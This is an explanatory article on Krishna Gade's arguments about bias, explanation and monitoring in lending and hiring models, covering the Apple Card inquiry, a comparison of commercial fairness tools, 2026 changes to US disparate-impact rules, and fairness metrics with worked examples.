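# Krishna Gade on algorithmic bias and fairness checks in deployed models

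## Gade's argument about bias in deployed models

Krishna Gade is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Fiddler AI, a Californian company that sells software for monitoring and explaining machine-learning models. He writes and speaks mostly about models that help decide who gets a loan or whose job application reaches a recruiter. He focuses on algorithmic bias, which occurs when a model systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that the purpose of the decision cannot justify. For example, a lender has a reason to reject applicants who are unlikely to repay, but not to reject women who are as likely to repay as the men it accepts. Sex, like race or age, is also a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination.

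Gade argues that one test before launch will not keep such bias out. Bias can enter through the data, the model's design, or changes in conditions after launch, and a test before launch can catch at most the first two. An early version of the argument appears in Gade's 2019 conference talk, *Challenges in addressing bias, fairness, and transparency in AI*. The abstract describes fairness as a difficult and subjective question and recommends monitoring the data, since nobody can run a randomised experiment with race or gender.

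### How a model picks up bias

A trained model is a program that gets its rules from data rather than from a programmer. To build one for lending, developers collect records of past applications, each with its inputs (income, debts, the amount requested) and a known result. A training procedure repeatedly runs these records through a formula with many adjustable numbers, compares the output with the recorded result, and changes the numbers to reduce the error. The developers then stop changing the numbers and run the model on new applications. Once it makes or informs real decisions, the model is called "deployed" or "in production".

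Models learn the patterns in their training records, including the unfair ones. Chris Nicholson, then chief executive of the AI company Skymind, said in Forbes' *Apple Card*, a 2019 round-up of expert comment on a credit card whose customers complained that women received lower limits, that developers turn to the past for data and, if they are careless, their algorithms learn its mistakes.

Deleting the column for sex or race does not prevent bias. Fiddler AI's *Explainable AI Goes Mainstream But Who Should Be Explaining?*, an unsigned company post, warns that a model can pick up bias from inputs that look harmless. One such input is a gap in employment history, because women take time out to raise children more often than men do. SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs opens AI 'black box' to solve bias problem* (2021), an interview with Gade and his co-founder Amit Paka, lists groups that are absent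 or underrepresented in the data among the main causes of bias. With few examples of a group, a model has little information on which to base predictions about its members.

Design matters too, and the most consequential choice is often what the model should predict. A model trained to predict whether loan officers approved past applications will learn the officers' habits, including their prejudices. If developers train it to predict repayment instead, it will learn something closer to what the lender wants to know, but only from people who got a loan. Mary Reagan of Fiddler AI makes the broader point in the company's *AI Explained Understanding Bias and Fairness in AI Systems* that bias can enter at any stage of development.

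Bias can also enter by a third route, after launch. In SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs aims to remove artificial intelligence bias inequities* (2021), Gade said that a model's predictions "can change over time based on the data it is receiving". A typical credit model's parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it, but the applicants change. The article's description of AI systems as constantly changing with what they learn is therefore misleading for such a model. If a lender expands into a new region, a model that treated last year's applicants evenly may treat some of this year's applicants worse.

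### Black boxes and explanations

Gade calls complex models black boxes. He says a person can open and read ordinary software, but not a model. This isn't literally true, since an engineer can print every number in a model, but there may be millions of them, and no single one represents a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income". Some models are also easier to read than others. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each input by a weight that anyone can read, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

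Explainable AI techniques show which inputs drove a model's prediction, and by how much. In the simplest, an analyst changes one input, keeps the rest fixed, and checks the output, without looking inside the model. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 and wants to borrow $20,000, but approves the same application when the analyst raises the salary to $50,000. The higher salary therefore changed the decision, at least for this applicant and loan size. On the podcast Datacast, Gade described this kind of what-if question as part of Fiddler's product, and gave a higher salary and a smaller loan as examples.

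Changing one input at a time gives a poor account of inputs that work together. Shapley values, a method from game theory, address this by averaging each input's effect over different combinations of the others. Gade (2022), in *AI regulations are here. Are you ready?*, names them among the methods Fiddler uses. If v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known, the Shapley value of input i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over every possible order of revealing the inputs, where S contains the inputs revealed before i.

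In a made-up example with two inputs, the average applicant scores 60. Revealing one applicant's low income changes the score to 50, revealing only their high debts changes it to 40, and revealing both changes it to 20. Income lowers the score by 10 points if it is revealed first and by 20 if second, so its Shapley value is the average, −15. Debts lower it by 20 or 30 points, so their Shapley value is −25. The two values add up to −40, the full drop from 60 to 20.

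Neither technique establishes that a model is fair. An explanation can show that a low salary led to a rejection, but not whether salary deserves that much weight. Changing "female" to "male" isn't possible when the model never receives the applicant's sex and instead infers it from employment gaps. To find that kind of bias, someone has to compare results across whole groups.

A rival remedy is to avoid black-box models. In ProSight's *Explainable AI*, a 2020 article for bankers, Gade presented explainable AI as a way to have both accuracy and transparency. *AI can be both accurate and transparent* (2023) also supports combining the two, but by a different route. Its researchers tested a wide range of models on nearly 100 datasets and found that 70% of the time, using a more explainable model did not reduce accuracy. In those cases, a lender could use the readable model and would have much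 less need for software that explains an unreadable one, so the case for Gade's approach is strongest in the other 30%.

### From the News Feed to Fiddler

Gade came to the subject through debugging. Before founding Fiddler, he spent nearly two years as an engineering manager on Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees. He told Datacast that the feed ran on a simple logistic regression in 2012, and that within four years Facebook had replaced it with collections of large models, some of them deep neural networks. When an employee complained about the feed, engineers could spend hours working out whether the data, the model or one of its inputs had caused the problem.

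His team first responded with a feed debugger, which began as an intern's project. It could show whether an old version of a model was still running, someone had set up an experiment badly, or bad data was flowing in, and which inputs had pushed a story up or down. A related tool, "Why am I seeing this?", gave every Facebook employee a readable reason for each story in their feed. Employees who disagreed could file a ticket with the team responsible for feed quality. Facebook later opened the tool to ordinary users. Gade calls it the industry's first large-scale explanation tool.

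He and Paka founded Fiddler in October 2018. He reasoned that most companies could not build such tools themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Fiddler Labs CEO Krishna Gade revamps AI models for trust and transparency* (2021), he recalled that many products at the time helped developers build AI quickly and accurately, but nothing helped them see what it did after deployment.

This background explains much of Gade's argument. On the News Feed, faults could appear anywhere at any time, complaints were often the first sign of them, and staff with the right tool could trace the cause. The analogy with discrimination is imperfect because people who are discriminated against may not know they have anything to complain about. A Facebook employee could judge that a story did not belong in the feed, but a woman whom a lender refuses cannot see the similar men it accepted.

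### The five stages

In the ProSight article Gade divided the life of a model into five stages and gave each a single line. In practice, a person's part in them looks roughly like this:

1. Examine the data for potential bias. A reviewer can count the records from each group, find out who made the past decisions, and ask for better data before training starts. Gade's reason for beginning here is that a flaw in the data carries through into everything the model does later.
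2. Check individual predictions. An analyst picks real applications, changes an input, and sees whether the answer moves for reasons a loan officer could defend to the customer.
3. Validate every version of the model for bias or suspicious performance. This is the point at which someone can refuse to launch. At a bank, the developers submit a report on the model to an internal risk team, which sends it back with comments or approves it.
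4. Keep track of all deployed models. It is bookkeeping, but a bank may have hundreds of models for credit risk, fraud and money laundering, and somebody needs to know which ones are out of date.
5. Monitor the deployed models for both performance and fairness. When an alert arrives, a person can look for the group or region where results have shifted, then retrain the model or take it out of service.

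The fifth stage matters to Gade because explanation alone comes too late. Fiddler AI's *TikTok and the Risks of Black Box Algorithms*, a post the company lists under his name, describes explainability on its own as "largely reactive" because it accounts for a decision the model has already made. The post also argues, in response to TikTok's promise to show regulators its algorithms, that handing over code does not make the algorithms' decisions understandable.

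Gade also wants people to approve or override sensitive decisions. This is a sensible safeguard against a model's odd mistakes, but it may not reduce bias, because some of that bias came from human decisions. A lender that lets staff overrule a model would also need to check the overrides for unfairness.

A larger gap is that none of the five stages establishes which differences between groups matter or how big a difference is too big. Software can report that a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, but someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly concluded that no practice, alone or combined with others, is a panacea against bias, and that current remedies lack guidance connecting them to society's values.

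### Responsibility and regulation

Gade used the title of a post on Fiddler AI's blog to ask who is to blame when AI goes wrong. Discussing the Apple Card, which Apple launched with Goldman Sachs, he told Forbes that such companies have "a moral obligation to test their products for bias before launching them publicly". He wanted humans to oversee the algorithms, and customer representatives to have the power to answer someone who asks why their credit limit is so low. He did not accept "It's just the algorithm" as an answer.

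That is a reasonable place to put it, but it assumes that companies will fix the problems they find and that everyone agrees the model made the decision. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a dispute where both assumptions are in doubt. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm they said had denied care that physicians had approved. They alleged that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and kept it running, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. If so, better monitoring would only have confirmed what the company already knew. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a clinical guide and never made coverage decisions. In that case, testing the model alone would miss the decisions people made.

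Gade told SiliconANGLE in December 2021 that AI regulation would become more common, and he thought it should. His reason was that some companies are unaware of the problem, while others will wait until it affects them. By then he had met regulators in Washington and worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, on managing the risks of AI in finance. A stronger argument for regulation, which Gade did not make, is that a biased refusal mostly harms the applicant and the lender may never notice it, so the lender may lose little by waiting.

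Gade's practical advice on regulation has been less reliable. In the 2022 article, he reported that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires creditors to explain algorithmic loan refusals, even when the model is a black box. But he then recommended that companies prepare mainly by complying with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and marketplaces. The separate AI regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 is much more relevant to a bank's credit model because it would place special duties on high-risk uses.

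### Fiddler's interest in the argument

Fiddler sells the checks that Gade recommends. Its product page *Deliver Responsible AI* advertises continuous monitoring that detects bias in data and models. Fiddler sponsored the SiliconANGLE interviews of May and June 2021, though the outlet states that sponsors have no editorial control. It also sponsored the 2022 article on regulation, which ends with a pitch for Fiddler's software. The public relations firm ZingPR reports in *AI bias exists. What can you do about it?* that it worked with Gade on the 2020 article for bankers, and calls the result "a successful placement". Gade told Datacast that Fiddler set out from its first day to promote the category of product it was building, with financial services as its main market.

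In November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and another startup, Dreadnode, for a reported total of $495 million (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Fiddler accounts for about four-fifths of that price, according to CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), a Chinese trade report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The purchase had not closed by 17 November, when EconoTimes published *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026). CrowdStrike is more interested in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, than in credit models.

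Gade's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong. Whether lending records carry old prejudices doesn't depend on who profits from saying so, and applicants change after launch regardless. But the interest does make his word weaker evidence. He would have reason to recommend continuous checks whether they worked well or badly, so a bank can learn little from his recommendation about how well they work. Outside evidence is most needed for the claims customers pay for, namely that the tools find real bias and that companies using them end up treating people more fairly.

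Fiddler has made much the same point about a competitor. When Google launched its own explanation service, Fiddler AI called for a "separation between church and state" in an unsigned post, arguing that a company that builds models should not also explain them. Unlike Google, Fiddler checks models that other firms have built, but those firms are its customers. By Fiddler's own reasoning, someone else should test whether its checks work.

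## Credit: the Apple Card and a test of fairness tools

Gade cites the Apple Card more than any other credit case. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched it in August 2019. The card carried Apple's name, but Goldman decided who got one, set their credit limits and ran customer service.

### The complaint and the inquiry

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a technology executive, complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. According to RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had asked for a higher limit without success, and the couple got no clearer reason than "it's just the algorithm". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. "I got 10x the credit limit," he wrote in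 a tweet quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

Goldman denied any intent to discriminate, saying it had no information about applicants' gender or marital status. But within days it reviewed both wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months to appeal.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings 16 months after the first complaint, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It looked for disparate treatment, which means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex in the decision, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral-looking policy that gives one group worse results. Analysts took Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints,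 and used regression, a statistical method, to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. The two groups had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind.

It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. The bank could do so every time, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Goldman assessed each applicant separately, though many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms. The spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

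The department was more critical of Goldman's customer service. It concluded that the bank had rushed to meet internal deadlines and seemed unprepared for a model whose results might surprise people. Customers had little information about their terms and, at first, no quick way to appeal. The department noted that federal law required lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not the size of a limit.

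The department published no figures from its regression. Goldman said it did not know which applicants were women, and the department did not explain how its analysts identified them. Outsiders therefore can't check how small the remaining difference was, or whether mistakes in identifying women hid a larger one. Still, data on nearly 400,000 people are much better evidence than the experience of a few couples, who came forward because their limits were so far apart.

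### What survives of Gade's version

In May 2021, two months after the regulator reported, Gade told SiliconANGLE that a husband and wife in the same household had received credit limits that differed tenfold, and that they probably had similar salaries and credit scores. Fiddler's summary of another interview, *How Explainable AI Keeps Decision-Making Algorithms Understandable, Efficient, and Trustworthy*, gives the gap as twentyfold. Wozniak had reported the first figure and Hansson the second. The remark about credit scores is a bigger problem, because the regulator had found that the spouses who complained typically had different scores. Neither write-up includes the regulator's conclusion.

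Gade's story combines two accusations, that the algorithm discriminated against women and that Goldman couldn't explain its decisions. The available evidence doesn't support the first. The second is partly right, because Goldman had reasons for its decisions and gave them to the regulator but not to its customers. According to the show notes for AI and the Future of Work's *Krishna Gade, CEO and Founder of Fiddler*, the episode covers how Apple "fumbled AI explainability". That is a fairer charge, although the department held Goldman mainly responsible.

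A bias test before launch probably wouldn't have changed anyone's limit. Goldman already had a programme for checking that its model ignored prohibited characteristics and would not produce disparate impacts, and the model would presumably have passed a test like the regulator's. Fiddler nevertheless claims that explainable AI would have let the team catch "an issue like this" before launch. In 2019, before the regulator published its findings, RAND made a similar claim about testing results by group.

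Explanation tools could have improved the phone calls. An agent might have told a customer that her limit was low because she had only one card in her own name, and she would have known what to dispute. The two wives got higher limits because people at the bank reviewed their files. This supports Gade's call for customer representatives who can answer such questions more than it supports his call for bias testing.

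### Why leaving sex out is not enough

The regulator cleared Goldman, but the bank's defence was still weak because other inputs, such as gaps in employment, can act as proxies for an applicant's sex.

In a made-up example, a lender sets a limit of $10,000 for applicants with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 for everyone else. If 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have such a mortgage, men receive an average limit of $7,600 and women $6,400. Women and men with the same mortgage record get the same limit, so a regression that controls for mortgage records would find no difference between the sexes.

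Whether the $1,200 gap is unfair depends on how well the mortgage record predicts repayment. If a wife pays half of a mortgage that is only in her husband's name, the lender underrates her, and comparing her with men who also lack a mortgage won't expose the error. The department acknowledged that credit scores can perpetuate inequality even when lenders use them lawfully, and gave payday loans as an example. Payday lenders typically don't report the loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports, so borrowers can damage their scores with these loans but do little to improve them.

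To measure any such gap, a lender has to know which applicants belong to which group. If it doesn't have that information, it must estimate it. For race, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines an applicant's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that an applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in 10,000 Black Americans but only 1 in 10,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are then four to one, a probability of 80%. The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

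Errors in the estimates of race can distort the measured gap. A Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white suburb will probably count as white. If such applicants tend to have higher incomes, the applicants still counted as Black will be poorer on average than Black applicants as a whole, and the measured gap will be too wide. Errors unrelated to income tend to make it too narrow.

### Seven companies' tools on the same models

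Researchers outside Fiddler have tested its software, but the public cannot see how it performed. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) compared tools from Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The two Stanford professors worked with FinRegLab, a research centre that Gade has also worked with. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the research.

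The data came from one of the three main US credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models had to predict who would seriously default on any card within two years. The researchers built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs. They also built two models that used all 652 inputs, a larger neural network and XGBoost, which adds together the predictions of many decision trees. Four of the companies also supplied their own models.

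XGBoost was the most accurate of the researchers' four models. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who didn't, it rated the defaulter as riskier 87% of the time, against 82% for the logistic regression. This may be one of the cases in which a lender loses some accuracy by using a more readable model, although the logistic regression also had far fewer inputs.

For one test, the researchers chose 3,000 applicants whose default risk XGBoost estimated at above 10%, and treated them as rejected. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that counted most against each applicant. Five companies took part, and the researchers added four versions of free, open-source tools. Six of these nine entries used SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant.

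Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's decision, so the researchers checked the answers indirectly. If a tool has found inputs that matter, other applicants with similar values for those inputs should mostly fail too. On the complex models, 9% of these similar applicants passed when SHAP had picked the inputs, and 28% when LIME had. On the logistic regression, 8% passed with SHAP and 18% with LIME.

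The researchers also counted how many of the four inputs were common to two tools. The last column groups inputs that describe similar information, such as different measures of a loan balance.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, similar inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| All using SHAP | 2.40 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| SHAP, picking only inputs that raised the risk | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
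| All using LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Two lenders with the same complex model and different tools could therefore give the same rejected applicant almost entirely different reasons. Some of these differences matter little. One tool may list mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, and the applicant would learn much the same from either. Grouping similar inputs roughly doubled the overlap across all nine tools, but more than half of the reasons still differed.

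Even a correct list of reasons may not help the applicant much. The researchers also asked the companies for changes that could get a rejected person accepted within a year. On the complex models, each input had only a small effect, so changing the suggested inputs often didn't work unless the changes were numerous or impractically large. An Apple Card customer might also have acted on a good explanation without getting the result they wanted.

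Blattner and Spiess reported each company's results under a code name and changed the code names between parts of the study. Some companies also skipped some tasks. Fiddler's use of Shapley values doesn't identify it either, since four of the five companies in the test of reasons used SHAP. Across the whole study, some tools reliably found inputs that mattered, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. A bank considering Fiddler's software can't tell from the study which kind it would get.

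### Finding a less discriminatory model

The study also covered differences between racial groups. The credit data did not include race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They then compared white applicants with a combined group of Black and Hispanic applicants, leaving out Asian applicants. They used each tool to identify the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap in predicted defaults. The best tools, which measured both how closely an input tracked race and how much it influenced the model, often agreed on at least five. Tools that measured only the link with race did poorly.

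Finding the inputs behind a gap proved much easier than closing the gap. Lenders have traditionally dropped or altered the inputs that contribute most to it. When the researchers followed companies' recommendations to drop a few of them, the gap did not shrink significantly, but the models became much less accurate. The gap probably persisted because, in a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, those that remain carry much of the same information about race. They also carry some of the lost information about repayment, but evidently not enough to keep the models accurate.

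Automated searches did better. In one common form, joint optimisation, the training procedure minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ is a number that the lender chooses. With λ at zero, the procedure looks only at accuracy. Raising λ makes it accept more error in exchange for a smaller gap, so a lender can train models at many settings and choose among them. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to guess an applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until the guesses fail. With methods like these, the companies produced a range of models that reduced the gap at a smaller cost in accuracy.

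These results weaken Gade's case for explanation as a remedy. He wants lenders to find the cause of a problem and retrain the model, but in this study a list of causes was a poor guide to retraining. Blattner and Spiess concluded with high confidence that building fairness into training is generally more effective than adjusting a model afterwards. Their models were rougher than those lenders use and had not gone through the usual fairness testing, so a bank may not see an improvement of the same size.

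Fairer alternatives also matter in disparate-impact cases. The person bringing the case first shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The claim can still succeed if another practice would reasonably meet that need with less harm. Automated search makes such alternatives easier to find, and a lender that finds one may have to explain why it didn't use it.

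The search also carries a legal risk, because some of these methods use race or sex during training. Some lenders fear this counts as disparate treatment, even when neither is an input to the finished model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* lists questions on which regulators could give guidance, including whether such methods are permissible.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

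Federal regulators have since removed much of the pressure to search at all. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law from the 1970s, forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, also contained an "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) eliminated the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

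The CFPB holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit tests based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. Consumer advocates reply in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had supported claims based on effects, known as disparate-impact claims, for 50 years. The Supreme Court accepted these claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but when Blattner and Spiess updated their study in 2023, it had not ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them too.

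Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to overturn the rule. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the first group, names SolasAI among the plaintiffs. SolasAI, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study, sells software for reducing discrimination in models, so it has a commercial interest in the old rule. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

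The change matters more for cards like Apple's than for mortgages. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards among the products the rule affects most. When that analysis appeared in May 2026, mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and the rule left state laws unchanged. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

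Lenders are also fighting some of the state rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's argument that New Jersey is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The same worry makes some lenders avoid debiasing methods.

Gade expected regulation of AI to become more common. For US credit cards, federal regulators have instead reduced regulation of disparate impact, though deliberate discrimination remains illegal. A national lender may now have to satisfy states such as New Jersey with tests that federal regulators no longer ask for.

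## Hiring: measuring outcomes across groups

Gade's main example from hiring is Hired, an online marketplace that matches technology workers with employers. In a July 2020 press release, Hired announced that it was adding Fiddler's software to explain and monitor the matching models it had built itself (TMCnet, 2020).

### What Hired and Fiddler published

Gade told the podcast Intelligent Automation Radio that Hired's staff had no clear way to find out why a model had rejected a candidate or matched one with a particular job. He said that Fiddler let them find out, and that as a result they were "treating candidates across different genders and ethnicities equitably". Fiddler's summary of the interview gives no figures to support this.

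According to Fiddler's announcement, engineers would use the software to monitor the models and trace drops in performance. Hired's staff would see what had driven a candidate's assessment, candidates would get advice on improving their profiles, and employers would learn why Hired had matched someone with their job. None of these uses involves comparing groups. Fiddler also promises that the software flags potential bias, but neither the announcement nor Gade's account names a fairness metric or compares results before and after Hired adopted the software. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Hired had a bias problem in 2020 or whether Fiddler helped to fix it.

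Hired later paid an independent company to audit its systems for racial, gender and age bias, in August 2022 and again by March 2023, according to its help page *Limiting algorithmic bias*. Hired calls the results favourable, but shows them only to clients who ask and sign a confidentiality agreement. Even if the audits were published, it would be hard to tell from them how much Fiddler contributed, because Hired was also changing how it trained its models. In a 2023 post on its website, Hired described oversampling, which gives extra weight to groups with few records by repeating their examples.

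Dave Walters, Hired's chief technology officer, argued in the same post that a few biased employers could not shift the model much, because Hired trains it on every employer's data. That protects candidates from a prejudice that only a few employers hold, but not from one that most share. Walters also said that Hired had developed its own way of advising rejected candidates because existing methods were slow, impractical or unreliable. Advising rejected candidates was one of the uses Fiddler had announced for its software, but Walters didn't mention the company.

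Gade's other remarks on hiring are brief. In SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, he warned that poor algorithms can reject people when screening their résumés. He also told Intelligent Automation Radio that in regulated uses such as recruiting, "explainability is a must-have" for compliance. The New York City law on automated hiring tools, which took effect in July 2023, instead requires a yearly bias audit that compares outcomes between groups, which a company would still need even if it could explain every rejection.

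### Three ways to compare groups

A fairness metric is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model selects a person, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and A is the person's group.

Demographic parity requires the model to select people from each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The impact ratio measures how far a group falls short of this:

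impact ratio of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) / highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule, from 1978 US federal guidelines, generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend a selection method that fails it. New York City's audits also use impact ratios, according to HiredScore, a maker of hiring software. But federal support for such tests has weakened. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

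Equal opportunity compares only the qualified people in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A made-up example shows how these metrics can disagree. An employer receives 800 applications and selects 320 people.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 160 | 160 |
| Selected and qualified | 140 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
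| Selection rate among the qualified | 70% | 90% |

Demographic parity holds and the impact ratio is 1.0. Equal opportunity fails, because a qualified woman has a 90% chance of selection and a qualified man has a 70% chance.

If the employer selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, equal opportunity holds because the selection rate among qualified applicants is 100% for both sexes. But the employer then selects 50% of all the men and 25% of all the women, so the impact ratio is 0.5 and the method fails the four-fifths rule.

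The employer could satisfy both metrics by selecting 140 qualified and 20 unqualified men, and 70 qualified and 90 unqualified women. Each sex would then have a selection rate of 40% overall and 70% among the qualified. But most of the women selected would be unqualified, compared with one in eight of the men. Equalised odds, a stricter metric, rules this out because it also requires equal selection rates among unqualified people.

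No useful model can meet equalised odds and demographic parity together when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants. If q is that share, t the selection rate among the qualified and f the rate among the unqualified, then

overall selection rate = t × q + f × (1 − q)

If two groups have the same t and f but different values of q, their overall selection rates differ unless t equals f. When t equals f, the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

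### Choosing a metric

The choice between these metrics is a value judgement that more data would not settle. An employer that chooses equal opportunity accepts the existing gap in qualifications, while one that chooses demographic parity has decided that the gap should not affect who gets selected, perhaps because women had fewer chances to gain the qualifications.

Equal opportunity also depends on who counts as qualified, which in hiring is often based on the past opinions of recruiters and managers. In the example above, suppose managers had wrongly marked 100 capable women as unqualified and the model selected 50 of them. The model would then have selected 140 of 200 qualified women, or 70%, the same rate as for men, and the apparent advantage for women would have come entirely from the managers' errors.

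Gade gives little guidance on which metric to choose. He told Datacast that companies should compare a model's performance across attributes such as gender, race and location, find the disparities and "take appropriate action". Neither this advice nor his five stages specifies a metric.

Fiddler's introduction to bias and fairness acknowledges that people disagree on how to define fairness. It recommends calibrating scores within each group, so that a given score means the same chance of success in every group. It also suggests separate cut-off scores for different groups, but warns that two nearly identical people could then get different decisions. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

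A company that calculates several metrics can usually find one that makes its model look good. Its results would be more convincing if it chose the metric before seeing them and published the reason for the choice. Hired did neither in its public statements.

### Fair on race and on sex, but not on both

Gade is more specific about intersectional fairness, which means fairness across combinations of attributes. He said on Datacast that a model can appear fair on race alone and on gender alone, yet have problems that show up only when someone combines them. Suppose 200 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

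| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% selected | 30% selected | 40% selected |
| Black | 30% selected | 50% selected | 40% selected |
| Both races | 40% selected | 40% selected | 40% selected |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for both race and sex, but the selection rate for white women and Black men is 0.6 times the rate for white men and Black women, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

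Three researchers at Fiddler proposed a way to catch this. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, divide people into every combination of the chosen attributes, calculate a metric for each subgroup, and compare the extremes:

worst-case ratio = lowest subgroup value / highest subgroup value

A ratio of 1 means that all subgroups have the same value. In the example above, the ratio is 30% / 50%, or 0.6. The method also works for tools that rank candidates. There, a subgroup's value is its share of the top places divided by its share of all candidates. If Black women are 25% of the candidates but hold two of the top 20 places, their value is 10% / 25%, or 0.4.

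The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts whether law graduates pass the bar exam. They measured the rate of false negatives, people who passed although the model predicted they would fail. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so the model seemed to favour women. But it was 3.9% for Black women, more than twice the 1.5% for white men. The highest rate was 6.5%, for Black men, and the lowest was 0.24%, for Asian women, a worst-case ratio of about 0.04. Some of that gap appeared because the researchers split a single "nonwhite" group into Black, Hispanic and Asian people, which they could have done without considering sex.

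The size of the ratio also depends heavily on how an analyst states the result. Among people who passed the exam, the model correctly classified 93.5% of the Black men and 99.8% of the Asian women. Equal opportunity compares these true positive rates, and their worst-case ratio is 0.94, which comfortably passes a four-fifths test. The ratio of false negative rates looks disastrous, even though equal false negative rates and equal opportunity are the same condition. A company that reported only the ratio of true positive rates would hide that Black men had 27 times the false negative rate of Asian women.

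When a subgroup is small, a single error can also change the worst-case ratio a lot. The false negative rate for Asian women, 0.2398%, matches one error among 417 people. If that is the source of the figure, the worst-case ratio would have been zero without that error.

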